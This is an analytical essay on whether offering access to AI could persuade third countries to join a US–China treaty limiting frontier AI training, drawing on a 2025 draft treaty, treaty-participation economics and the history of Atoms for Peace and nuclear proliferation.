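# Offering access to AI in exchange for restraint: could benefit sharing bring other countries into a US–China AI treaty?

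## What would a US–China AI treaty ask of other countries?

Some researchers want an international treaty to limit the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their proposals usually start with the United States and China, where most of that development happens, and assume that other countries, called third states here, will join later. By signing, third states would give up things that a government with ambitions in AI might well want to keep.

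One way to win other countries over is an access-for-restraint bargain, in which a country gives up a dangerous use of a technology in return for access to, or help with, its permitted uses. This is one kind of benefit sharing, which covers any deliberate effort to give other countries access to a technology, its proceeds or the means to develop it. Benefit sharing doesn't always require restraint, as when a government donates computing time to foreign universities and asks for nothing back. As of December 2026, no treaty limits frontier AI, so the terms one might demand or offer exist only in drafts.

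### Why a treaty, and why two countries first

Many of these proposals stem from worry about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Training sets the billions of numerical parameters that determine how a modern AI model behaves, and nobody can reliably predict from these what the model will do in situations unlike its training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on course to solve this problem before someone builds superintelligence, and that the result could be human extinction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that campaigns for a halt. They say many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, which they consider unacceptably high.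 They add that people who doubt the forecast might still want a halt, because it would also reduce the risks of misuse, mass unemployment and military instability.

A developer who shares the worry still has a reason to continue, since its rivals probably will. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such a treaty might end, Finke (2026) assumes an American lead of about seven months. With either estimate, a one-country pause achieves very little, so China has to be part of the treaty from the start.

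Starting with only the US and China is more practical. Both have the diplomatic influence to persuade other countries to join, and rules are quicker to change when only two governments have to agree, which matters because AI is changing fast.

### What a third state would give up

The central limit in the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. No party could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or allow anyone in its territory to do so. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art when the group was writing, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit. The group deliberately set the limit below current practice because better algorithms and data keep improving what models trained with a given amount of compute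 can do.

A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission. The developer would hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and could use only techniques on an approved list. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no approval. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. The reason for this limit is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall these models, but a treaty might stop people from building much more powerful ones on top of them. The draft also allows for exceptions, for instance for medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

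Most third states train nothing near the limit, so they would be giving up a future option. The loss would be more immediate for middle powers such as India, France, Japan, South Korea and Canada, which have considerable wealth or technical capacity but do not lead in frontier AI. A French or South Korean company that builds general-purpose models would have to stop at a scale that dozens of existing models have passed.

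The draft also restricts hardware, because a cap on training is hard to enforce without knowing where the chips are. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips) would have to sit in a declared facility under continuous monitoring, and each party would have 120 days to find and register all of its own. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover nearly every university cluster and commercial data centre but almost no hobbyists. The threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore do a little unapproved medium-scale training, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow.

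Owners could still own their chips and run existing models on them, but they would lose privacy. Owners of small clusters might also have to give up physical possession by moving their chips to larger monitored sites. If inspectors could not determine what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

The limits on research would intrude most on a country's domestic life. Parties would have to prevent work that makes general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, research on training across scattered small clusters, and the design or manufacture of better AI chips. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue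 for it here because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, which is below the approval threshold and about three days' work for those same sixteen chips. Without the research ban, the treaty would have to cover ever smaller machines and eventually home computers.

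Other countries would also have to accept a treaty run by an Executive Council whose only members, at first, would be the United States and China. The Council appoints the head of the technical body that does the daily work, and each member can veto that body's decisions. Other countries may join the Council later if its members agree. Until then, they can attend a review conference every three years and make recommendations, which the Council doesn't have to adopt. Amendments take effect when the Council agrees on them, so the United States and China could change the treaty after a third country had signed it, without that country's consent.

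Inspections would be lopsided in the same way. Any party could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, which the host country would have to open within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But the Council would approve inspections by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own soil, while countries such as India and France could not. The draft's commentary likens the Council to the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. That comparison is too favorable, because the board has 35 member states, most of them without nuclear weapons.

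A country could leave the treaty, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. The treaty would also worsen a country's outside option, which is what it can get if it does not join. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, and the draft allows sabotage or military strikes, as a last resort, against anyone who appears to be building superintelligence.

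The United States and China would accept the same caps on training, chips and research as other countries, but would give up more models and revenue because they would be stopping the world's two largest AI programmes. They would, however, keep control of the rules, including the power to decide when the limits end.

### Why two countries would not be enough

Scher and colleagues want to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe, and a single failure anywhere would defeat that aim. A treaty between the US and China alone might be enough if the aim were only to slow AI down. They contrast their aim with the record of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is generally credited with keeping the number of nuclear powers down even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons. On their view, the same partial success with superintelligence would be a catastrophe.

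They object that a two-country pause would last only until the next developer caught up, "likely in a couple of years". This rough estimate rests on comparisons of national AI capabilities in 2025, and covers only the time a follower would need to reach the frontier as it stood then. They say it is unclear how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. The treaty itself could also change the follower's pace. Members would stop selling it chips and stop publishing the research it learns from, which would slow it down. But investors and researchers whose work the treaty had stopped in the US or China would have a reason to move to the follower's country, which could speed it up.

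Finke describes how a non-member could cause the treaty to collapse well before it built anything dangerous. A country that had lagged far behind might acquire enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and start to build a data centre. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt frontier data centre is 12 months, and developers have completed a frontier facility in as little as four. The members would want time to respond, so Finke recommends letting them withdraw at four months' notice instead of the 12 months the 2025 draft requires. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can justify leaving a treaty. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members is a likely example, in which case one country's refusal to join could free all the members to leave. Finke's scenario still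 allows for some weak non-members, whereas the draft requires every country to take part.

A US–China treaty would probably depend most on a few other countries, some of them because they supply chips or the equipment to make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and two or three firms dominate high-bandwidth memory, the other key component. Limits on chips would be very hard to enforce if those companies' governments refused to cooperate. Including Taiwan would be diplomatically difficult because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound without signing, much as it already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They expect nearly all countries to join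 eventually because of the founders' influence and benefits such as access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

### Where US–China talks stand in late 2026

The two governments are talking, but about much less than this. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to open an official dialogue on AI, the first since May 2024, as Xiao (2026) recounts in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. At a second summit in Washington in September, they named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The name can be misleading, because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The dialogue's stated purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet that Prokerala quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*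 (2026).

The third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Washington had tightened its controls on chip exports to China just before the meeting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The leaders disagreed sharply on wider rules. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

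Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their treaty that starts with joint declarations and voluntary transparency, moves on to secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only then reaches binding limits. The incident channel fits the early part of that path. The two governments have announced no cap on training and no count of chips. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would prefer to stop about here. They want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practice that excludes export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. But chips and models are the obvious things to offer a third state in return for restraint, so excluding them would leave little to bargain with.

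### Three earlier bargains

Governments have traded access for restraint before, and three cases are most relevant to AI. In 1953, President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, which offered other countries American nuclear technology for peaceful use. It is the natural test of whether a supplier can share a technology without also spreading its dangerous use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the offer into a legal right. Article IV affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear technology, while the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. The 2025 draft takes its preamble from that treaty and shares its unequal structure, so it matters whether the promise of access persuaded countries to accept a lesser status.

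The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used money to encourage countries to join. Its Multilateral Fund, created in 1990, pays developing countries the extra cost of complying. China and India, two large countries with growing industries and good reasons to stay out, joined after governments had agreed to create the fund.

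## When does an offer of benefits make a country join a treaty and keep to it?

No court can make a country sign a treaty, and very little can stop one from leaving. Barrett built a theory of treaties on this fact in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Because no third party will enforce a treaty, it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must do better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating. This is rarely the case at first. Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a treaty must change incentives until countries gain by cooperating, and that most treaties fail to change behaviour much. The theory was developed for pollution, but most of it applies to any treaty in which many countries hold back for a common benefit.

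### Free-riding

A country free-rides when it benefits from other countries' restraint without restraining itself. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) shows how strong the temptation is. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but gets only a share of the benefit, so it will make only a small cut on its own. Ten equal countries, each acting alone, would cut emissions by a tenth of the amount that would be best for them all. With countries of realistic sizes, the figure is about 12 per cent.

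Small groups can improve on this a little. Two countries that take each other's benefits into account will both cut emissions more, and neither gains by dropping out. But as more countries join, the members agree to deeper cuts, and each saves more by leaving while the others carry on. In Nordhaus's simplest model, only groups of two or three are stable. Barrett likewise found that treaties achieve little when many countries share the problem. Nordhaus suggests that the United States and China may have formed one of these small groups with their 2014 climate agreement. If so, getting other countries to join a US–China AI treaty would be much harder than reaching the treaty itself.

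A country can compare joining a treaty with having no treaty at all, or with staying out while others join. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, call a coalition profitable if its members do better than they would with no treaty, and stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The argument that everyone is better off with an AI treaty than without one shows only that the treaty is profitable, so a third state could accept the argument and still stay out.

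### A condition for joining

One inequality puts these considerations together. A country joins if

qA + S + P ≥ R

A is the value of the access the treaty offers, beyond what the country could get without joining, and q is the country's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the access will last. S is the security it gains from its own membership. P is the penalty for staying out, and R is what it loses by accepting restraint. To avoid double counting, P includes the loss of any chips the country can buy today but couldn't if it refused to join, and A includes anything new that the treaty offers.

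S is usually small because countries can free-ride. A country gets the safety from other members' restraint whether or not it signs, so S includes only the extra safety from its own signature.

Take a state close to the frontier of AI, with R = 40, A = 30 and S = 2. The units are invented.

| Situation | A | q | S | P | qA + S + P | Decision (R = 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild penalty | 30 | 0.9 | 2 | 5 | 34 | Refuses |
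| Stiffer penalty | 30 | 0.9 | 2 | 15 | 44 | Joins |
| Stiffer penalty, less trust | 30 | 0.5 | 2 | 15 | 32 | Refuses |
| Stiffer penalty, rival supplier | 10 | 0.9 | 2 | 15 | 26 | Refuses |

The loss of trust takes away 12 units, more than the stiffer penalty added. With P at 15, the state needs to be about 77 per cent confident that access will last. The rival supplier, which offers most of the same access without conditions, does even more damage. Perfect trust would then bring the sum only to 27, and at the old level of trust the founders would have to raise the penalty to 29.

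For a state with no frontier programme, R is near zero, so a modest offer of access is enough to get it to sign. But signing restrains it little today, because it wasn't going to train a frontier model this year anyway. Its signature might still be worth having, since it commits the state before it has a programme to lose and makes it harder for developers to move there. If the state later becomes able to train such models, its R will rise, and a package that was generous when it signed may no longer be enough to keep it in the treaty.

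Superintelligence could make S much larger than it is for climate. Emissions add up, so one country's refusal makes a small difference, whereas a single country that built superintelligence could undo everyone else's restraint. A near-frontier state might also expect its refusal to bring the treaty down, as in Finke's scenario. In the first row of the table, S would only have to rise from 2 to 8 for the state to join. (Nordhaus left catastrophic thresholds out of his model, and expected them to raise a different set of problems.)

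Finke notes, however, that a government's incentive to sign depends on how strongly it believes in both the risks and the benefits of AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar point about the leading state. A state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race might still prefer a treaty, under plausible assumptions about the value of winning and the probability of catastrophe. If it thinks the risk is low, it may refuse unless the trailing state offers concessions.

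Some treaties take effect only once enough countries have ratified them, in an attempt to make every signature decisive. In principle this stops free-riding, because a country that stays out loses the whole benefit. But the threat that the others won't act without that country is seldom credible, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in *International Climate Change Agreements* (2001), because they usually have reason to act anyway. A treaty that starts with the United States and China wouldn't carry this threat at all, since it would already be in force when other countries decided whether to join.

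### Penalties for staying out

Nordhaus modelled a club whose members set a minimum price on carbon and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The model's figures for the United States fit the condition well. If the price is $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide and the other rich countries have joined, joining would cost the United States an extra $11.6 billion a year in emission cuts (R). It would save an extra $3.4 billion in climate damage (S), on top of the $7.3 billion it would avoid even if it stayed out. Without a tariff, the United States would therefore stay out.

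With a 4 per cent tariff, however, joining would leave the United States $44.1 billion a year better off. It would avoid losing $15.6 billion in trade, which is P, and gain $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the countries still outside, which is the closest equivalent here to A. The tariff gain would shrink as the club grew, because there would be fewer outsiders to tax.

Without a tariff, none of the model's 15 regions joined. With a target of $25 per tonne, a tariff of 2 per cent or more was enough for full participation. With a $100 target, even a 10 per cent tariff was not enough, and medium tariffs produced less restraint than they did with a $50 target. The cost of restraint rises steeply as the cuts get deeper, but the tariff does no more harm than before. This is a bad sign for an AI treaty as strict as the 2025 draft, because a penalty that works for a less demanding treaty may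 do very little for a strict one.

Nordhaus also assumes that countries will amend trade law to allow the tariffs and prohibit retaliation. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, is less optimistic, because punishments must be severe to work but typically become less credible as they become more severe. They must also be legitimate, or they may start a trade war. The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members in the restricted chemicals is the encouraging exception.

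A tariff in Nordhaus's model benefits the country that imposes it, but the penalties in the 2025 AI draft don't. A country that refuses to sell chips loses sales, and one that launches a military strike could lose far more. Carraro and Siniscalco warn that some members may lose by carrying out sanctions even when they gain from the agreement. So a third state will discount P by the chance that the founders will carry out the penalty, much as it discounts A by q. That chance is higher if both superpowers apply pressure together, as Washington and Moscow did according to one theory of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

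### Side payments

A side payment is a benefit that members give another country in return for joining. It can be money, technology or a concession on something unrelated. In *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) showed that members can pay for a larger coalition out of the gains it produces, and in some cases can bring in every country. This requires some form of commitment, because the paying members are also tempted to free-ride, and their payments would end if they left.

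Nordhaus thinks that side payments make coalitions less stable. Suppose three regions divide a surplus of 300 units by majority vote, starting with 100 each. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but the excluded region can then offer one of them a better deal, and the bargaining never settles. This example depends on majority rule. In the 2025 draft, the United States and China would run the treaty by consensus, so no group of third states could redivide the benefits. The two founders could still do so at everyone else's expense, which is a reason for a low q for a third state.

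Treaty members can withhold access to technology from outsiders, unlike a benefit such as a stable climate. Carraro and Siniscalco therefore suggest linking the agreement on the common problem to an agreement on something members can withhold, such as cooperation on research. This works when little of the technology leaks to non-members. An open-weight model adds no incentive to join, however good it is, because outsiders can use it too. They also found that members may prefer to shut out some countries that would like to join, because the competitive advantage from shared technology shrinks as more countries get it.

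All of this assumes that countries pay what they promise. Kapstein (2025), in *Side Payments in World Politics*, argues that side payments work only if they are credible, but nobody enforces them. Rich countries have paid billions less in climate finance than they promised, according to Princeton SPIA's *When do side payments between countries generate positive results*, an account of the same research.

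### Signatures and restraint

In Barrett's view, an effective climate treaty must get countries to join, get them to comply, and require substantial cuts, all at the same time. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission limits for industrialised countries, shows how easily a treaty can achieve one of these at the expense of the others, since many countries joined but it restrained them very little. China and India joined because the treaty required no cuts from them. Russia joined with a limit well above what it was emitting. Canada accepted a real limit, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent over it, and its government had given up on meeting it.

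Compliance is harder to secure than membership because a member can cheat in secret and keep the benefits. In the second row of the table, a state that joins and then cheats gains 40 units by avoiding restraint and loses 2 in security, for a net gain of 38. If inspectors catch it, it loses 42, made up of access worth 27 and a penalty of 15. To deter cheating, the inspectors would need at least a 90 per cent chance of catching it. That assumes conditionality, a rule that a state receives benefits only while it keeps its commitments. If access continued regardless, a state that was certain to be caught would lose only 15 and would still gain by cheating.

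More inspection can make a treaty less attractive, because countries dislike being inspected. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models AI restraint between two rivals, sets separate conditions for deterrence and participation. Monitoring has to be intense enough to make secret progress a bad gamble, but not so burdensome that the agreement is worse than an open race. In the paper's numerical example, a country will tolerate monitoring that turns up a violation at most about once every 18 months on average. At that rate, deterrence works only if inspectors have at least roughly seven months to catch a cheat. If a country could break out faster than that, no level of monitoring would satisfy both conditions.

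The timing of benefits also matters, because a country that receives everything on signing has no further reason to comply. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model this as a game between a leader in AI and a laggard. The laggard gives up research, and each time the leader makes a discovery it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes. A lump sum fails because the laggard can take it and keep racing. Regular cash payments can also fail, because the leader pulls further ahead while the laggard stands still, until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader has no need to pay. Expecting this, the laggard refuses the deal. Sharing technology avoids the problem because the gap doesn't grow, so the laggard can always go back to racing.

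For some values in the model, only cash payments can prevent a race. In the model, the leader also keeps working towards transformative AI, whereas the 2025 draft would stop the leaders too. Stopping them would make the gap widen more slowly, which would make regular payments more believable but leave fewer new discoveries to share. The objection to lump sums applies whether or not the leaders stop.

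### What payments can encourage

Once countries know that restraint earns a reward, some will hold out for more. After the United States abandoned Kyoto, Canada and Japan refused to ratify until the other parties let them count more of the carbon absorbed by their forests and land. Barrett describes this as securing participation by weakening the treaty's overall effect. The state in the second row of the table would gain 4 units by joining on the terms offered, but if it knows that the founders badly need it, it has good reason to refuse and ask for more. When a treaty can work only if almost every capable country joins, each of them has this bargaining power. Offering all countries the same package by a fixed formula would help if the founders could stick to it when an important country refused.

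Payment can also reward a country for creating the problem. The Kyoto Protocol let companies in developing countries earn credits for cutting emissions, including HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making refrigerants. Some factories could earn almost twice as much from destroying the gas as from selling the refrigerant, so they had a reason to make more refrigerant in order to have more gas to destroy. Eliminating the gas directly would have cost less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits.

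An AI treaty that offered benefits according to R could have the same effect. A state with no frontier programme would get a small offer and a state with a threatening one would get a large offer, so a government might start a programme in order to trade it for benefits. Stafford and Trager's results also suggest an incentive to advance. In one of their examples, the leader shares technology with a laggard two steps behind, but not with one three steps behind. A laggard only one step behind would rather race. A country slightly too far behind to get a deal would therefore gain from catching up a little. Negotiators could remove some of the incentive by basing benefits on each country's chips and training runs at some date before the talks began. But the most advanced laggards could still refuse, and their restraint matters most.

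### What the condition leaves out

The inequality treats a country as one person weighing gains against losses. Nordhaus makes the same assumption, and sets aside what he calls "partisan, ideological, myopic, and other nonoptimizing behaviors". Such behaviors can decide the outcome. The United States helped to design Kyoto but never ratified it. One Canadian government ratified it, and a later one gave up on complying. Under an AI treaty, the burden of restraint would fall heavily on a few companies and laboratories, while the benefits of access might be spread over hospitals, universities and businesses that would hardly notice the treaty. The companies and laboratories would therefore probably lobby harder than the beneficiaries.

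Status and fairness also affect whether countries join. Some governments will want a frontier model of their own for prestige, and access to another country's model is a poor substitute. Others may reject terms they had no part in setting, even if those terms would leave them better off. Barrett recalls that when Britain brought climate change to the UN Security Council, many countries without a seat there were angry because they wanted the issue kept in the General Assembly, where every country has a vote. Terms set by the US and China alone would be even harder to accept.

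One could add these things to R, but the terms also affect one another. A government may trust the founders' promises less if they have just threatened it. If raising P from 5 to 15 also cut q from 0.9 to 0.55, the near-frontier state's total would fall from 34 to 33.5, so the threat would make it slightly less willing to join.

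## Did Atoms for Peace buy restraint or spread nuclear capability?

Atoms for Peace gave countries access to nuclear technology more than a decade before any treaty required them to give up nuclear weapons. It shows what can happen when a supplier offers benefits first and asks for serious restraint later. Hatz's *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* notes that some AI proposals borrow from the program.

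### What the United States offered

President Eisenhower proposed in his *Atoms for Peace Speech*, given at the United Nations in December 1953, that the nuclear powers give uranium and other nuclear material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would use it for medicine, farming and electricity generation around the world. Eisenhower hoped the contributions would also leave less material for American and Soviet bombs.

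The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had stopped nearly all American nuclear cooperation with other countries, even with Britain and Canada, which had worked on the wartime bomb. In August 1954 Congress replaced it with an act that let the government share civilian technology and export nuclear material if the receiving country had signed a cooperation agreement. Turkey signed the first agreement in 1955, and dozens of countries followed.

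An early agreement typically covered a small research reactor, used for training and experiments rather than electricity. The United States offered up to $350,000 towards each reactor and leased out the fuel. At first a country could have no more than 6 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, in uranium enriched to at most 20 per cent. That was too little and too dilute for a bomb, which takes roughly 25 kilograms at around 90 per cent. The United States later relaxed these limits. In the 1960s it supplied Iran with a research reactor and weapons-grade uranium to run it, as Fuhrmann recounts in the 2008 dissertation *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*.

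The programme also trained foreign scientists. One of them later led South Africa's nuclear explosives programme in the 1970s, according to Fuhrmann's summary of the book *Atomic Assistance* (2012).

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, but it never became the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described. The United States and other suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers, and the Soviet Union ran a similar programme for its allies and other friendly countries.

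### What the recipients promised

Under the 1954 act, a recipient had to guarantee that it would not use what it received for nuclear weapons, for research on them or for any other military purpose, and that it would not pass anything on without American permission. These guarantees covered only the supplied material and equipment. A country could still build a bomb with uranium and machinery from elsewhere, using whatever its scientists had learned, without breaking them.

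Restraint therefore meant giving up almost nothing (R in the condition for joining was close to zero), so the long list of signatories shows little about whether access can persuade countries to accept restraint.

The safeguards, meaning the inspections and accounting that check for diversion, were also weak. American agreements usually gave American inspectors the right to visit, but other suppliers often asked only for a written assurance. The IAEA could inspect only projects it had helped or that governments chose to place under its supervision. Its first inspection rules, in 1961, applied only to reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat. Until 1978, the United States did not require recipients of its nuclear exports to accept safeguards on every nuclear facility they had, as Miller (2017) notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*.

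### How India made a bomb from a gift

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, largely as foreign aid. The United States sold India 21 tons of heavy water to slow the reactor's neutrons. The reactor became known as CIRUS, for Canada, India and the United States. India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and gave the United States a similar assurance about the heavy water. Neither agreement provided for inspections or defined "peaceful".

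The choice of reactor made this much riskier. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, which India could mine and turn into fuel itself, so India didn't depend on other countries for enriched fuel. Reactors of this type are also very good at making plutonium for weapons. CIRUS started up in 1960, and by the mid-1960s India had its own plant for separating plutonium from the used fuel.

The suppliers then tried to tighten the terms. The United States in 1970 and Canada in 1971 told India that they would treat any nuclear explosion as a breach of its assurances. India rejected this interpretation. On 18 May 1974 it set off a device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The phrase was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the United States had itself spent years studying the use of nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. Raja Ramanna, who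 had led the Indian team, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, but the reactor was already India's. It went on making plutonium, with a long break for repairs, until 2010.

India might well have built a bomb without CIRUS. It had capable scientists and a determined nuclear establishment, and in 1985, eleven years after its test, it started up a larger plutonium-producing reactor of its own. This gap suggests that the Canadian reactor could have saved India roughly eleven years, though probably less, because India would have hurried to build its own reactor without it.

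India's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur, did not supply the plutonium for the 1974 test. An American company built the station, which ran on enriched American fuel and was open to inspectors. India's need for the fuel gave Washington some leverage, but Washington made little use of it. According to Miller, the United States imposed sanctions on India in the late 1970s and then waived them because other foreign-policy aims mattered more. When a change in American law threatened the fuel shipments, France took over as supplier.

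### How Taiwan gave one up

In 1973 Taiwan started up a reactor of much the same Canadian design as CIRUS, and it ran a secret weapons programme alongside it. But Taiwan was also building a large nuclear power industry. It imported more than 80 per cent of its energy, mostly as oil, and the government saw nuclear power as the way to reduce that dependence. The power stations would run on enriched uranium from the United States.

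In 1977 the United States pressed Taiwan to stop work that could lead to a nuclear bomb, and Taiwan complied. Most of the Taiwanese officials at a meeting that year had argued for giving in, because nuclear plants would soon supply half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

South Korea faced similar pressure in the same decade. It wanted to buy a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel. The United States threatened to cut off nuclear supplies, and Canada threatened to block the sale of power reactors unless Seoul dropped the plan. South Korea had just learned from the 1973 oil crisis how badly it needed another source of energy, and it too gave up its weapons programme.

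Fuel was only part of the reason. Miller says American threats to end military protection and foreign aid played a key role in both countries. A supplier that was not also their protector would have had much less leverage. Taiwan's restraint also did not last without further pressure. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States with evidence of renewed weapons work, Washington made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

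### Which kinds of help spread weapons

Political scientists have since looked for a pattern across all countries. Their results appear to conflict, but the studies cover very different kinds of help, from bomb designs to power stations.

Help with the most dangerous technology has the clearest link to weapons. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) found that countries that received "sensitive" nuclear assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, as were countries above a certain level of industrial development. Sensitive assistance means help with designing or building a weapon, large transfers of bomb material, or help with plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium. Of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, three (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received such help.

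This is weak evidence about Atoms for Peace, however. France gave Israel a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend its nuclear tests. China gave Pakistan a weapon design and highly enriched uranium. Both suppliers knew they were helping another country towards a bomb, and they were not seeking restraint in return.

A better test is the IAEA's aid programme, which is supposed to be peaceful. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, counted each country's aid projects from 1972 to 2000 that involved the nuclear fuel cycle, such as prospecting for uranium, making fuel and designing reactors. They then tested whether these projects predicted a weapons programme the following year. For an average country, going from 0.7 active projects to 4.1 raised the estimated chance of having a weapons programme from 0.14 per cent to 0.75 per cent. For a country like Iran in 2000,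 an increase of the same size raised it by 12 percentage points.

Pakistan shows how this could happen. The IAEA supported 166 projects there from 1973 onwards. A former inspector told Brown and Kaplow that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources that this aid had helped to develop. Vetting was still poor much later. The US government flagged 1,565 aid projects between 1998 and 2006 as possible proliferation risks, and only 3 per cent came with any description beyond a title.

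Researchers disagree most about the effects of civilian cooperation in general. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, particularly if they also faced military threats. The result held even for seemingly innocuous help, such as training scientists, and Fuhrmann concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is free of proliferation risk. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) challenged the article in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal. Brown and Kaplow later found that bilateral agreements had no significant effect after accounting for IAEA aid, although their data start in 1972 and so omit the early years of Atoms for Peace.

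Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civil cooperation may often have hampered developing countries' capacity to build weapons.

Miller looked only at nuclear power. The data record whether each country started a weapons programme in each year from 1954 to 2000. The result depends on whether a country with a reactor still under construction counts as having nuclear power.

| What counts as a nuclear energy programme | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, with an energy programme | Without one |
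|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% (1 start in 592 country-years) | 0.25% (14 in 5,606) |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% (4 in 780) | 0.20% (11 in 5,418) |

In the second row the risk is more than twice as high with an energy programme, but the comparison is based on four cases. One of them is Iran, which had suspended work on its power reactor when it began its weapons programme. Countries that build power stations also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes weapons easier to build anyway. After Miller adjusted for this, the odds were 40 per cent higher with an energy programme, a difference that chance could easily explain. Basic industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

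Among countries that did try to get the bomb, those with energy programmes succeeded in four of nine cases, and those without in three of eight. With so few cases, neither comparison can rule out a modest effect, but a large one would be hard to reconcile with these figures.

### Why the studies disagree

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because they count different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Fuhrmann counts them as recipients, while Miller counts them as countries without an energy programme. So Fuhrmann could be right that cooperation agreements raise the risk, and Miller could be right that power stations don't.

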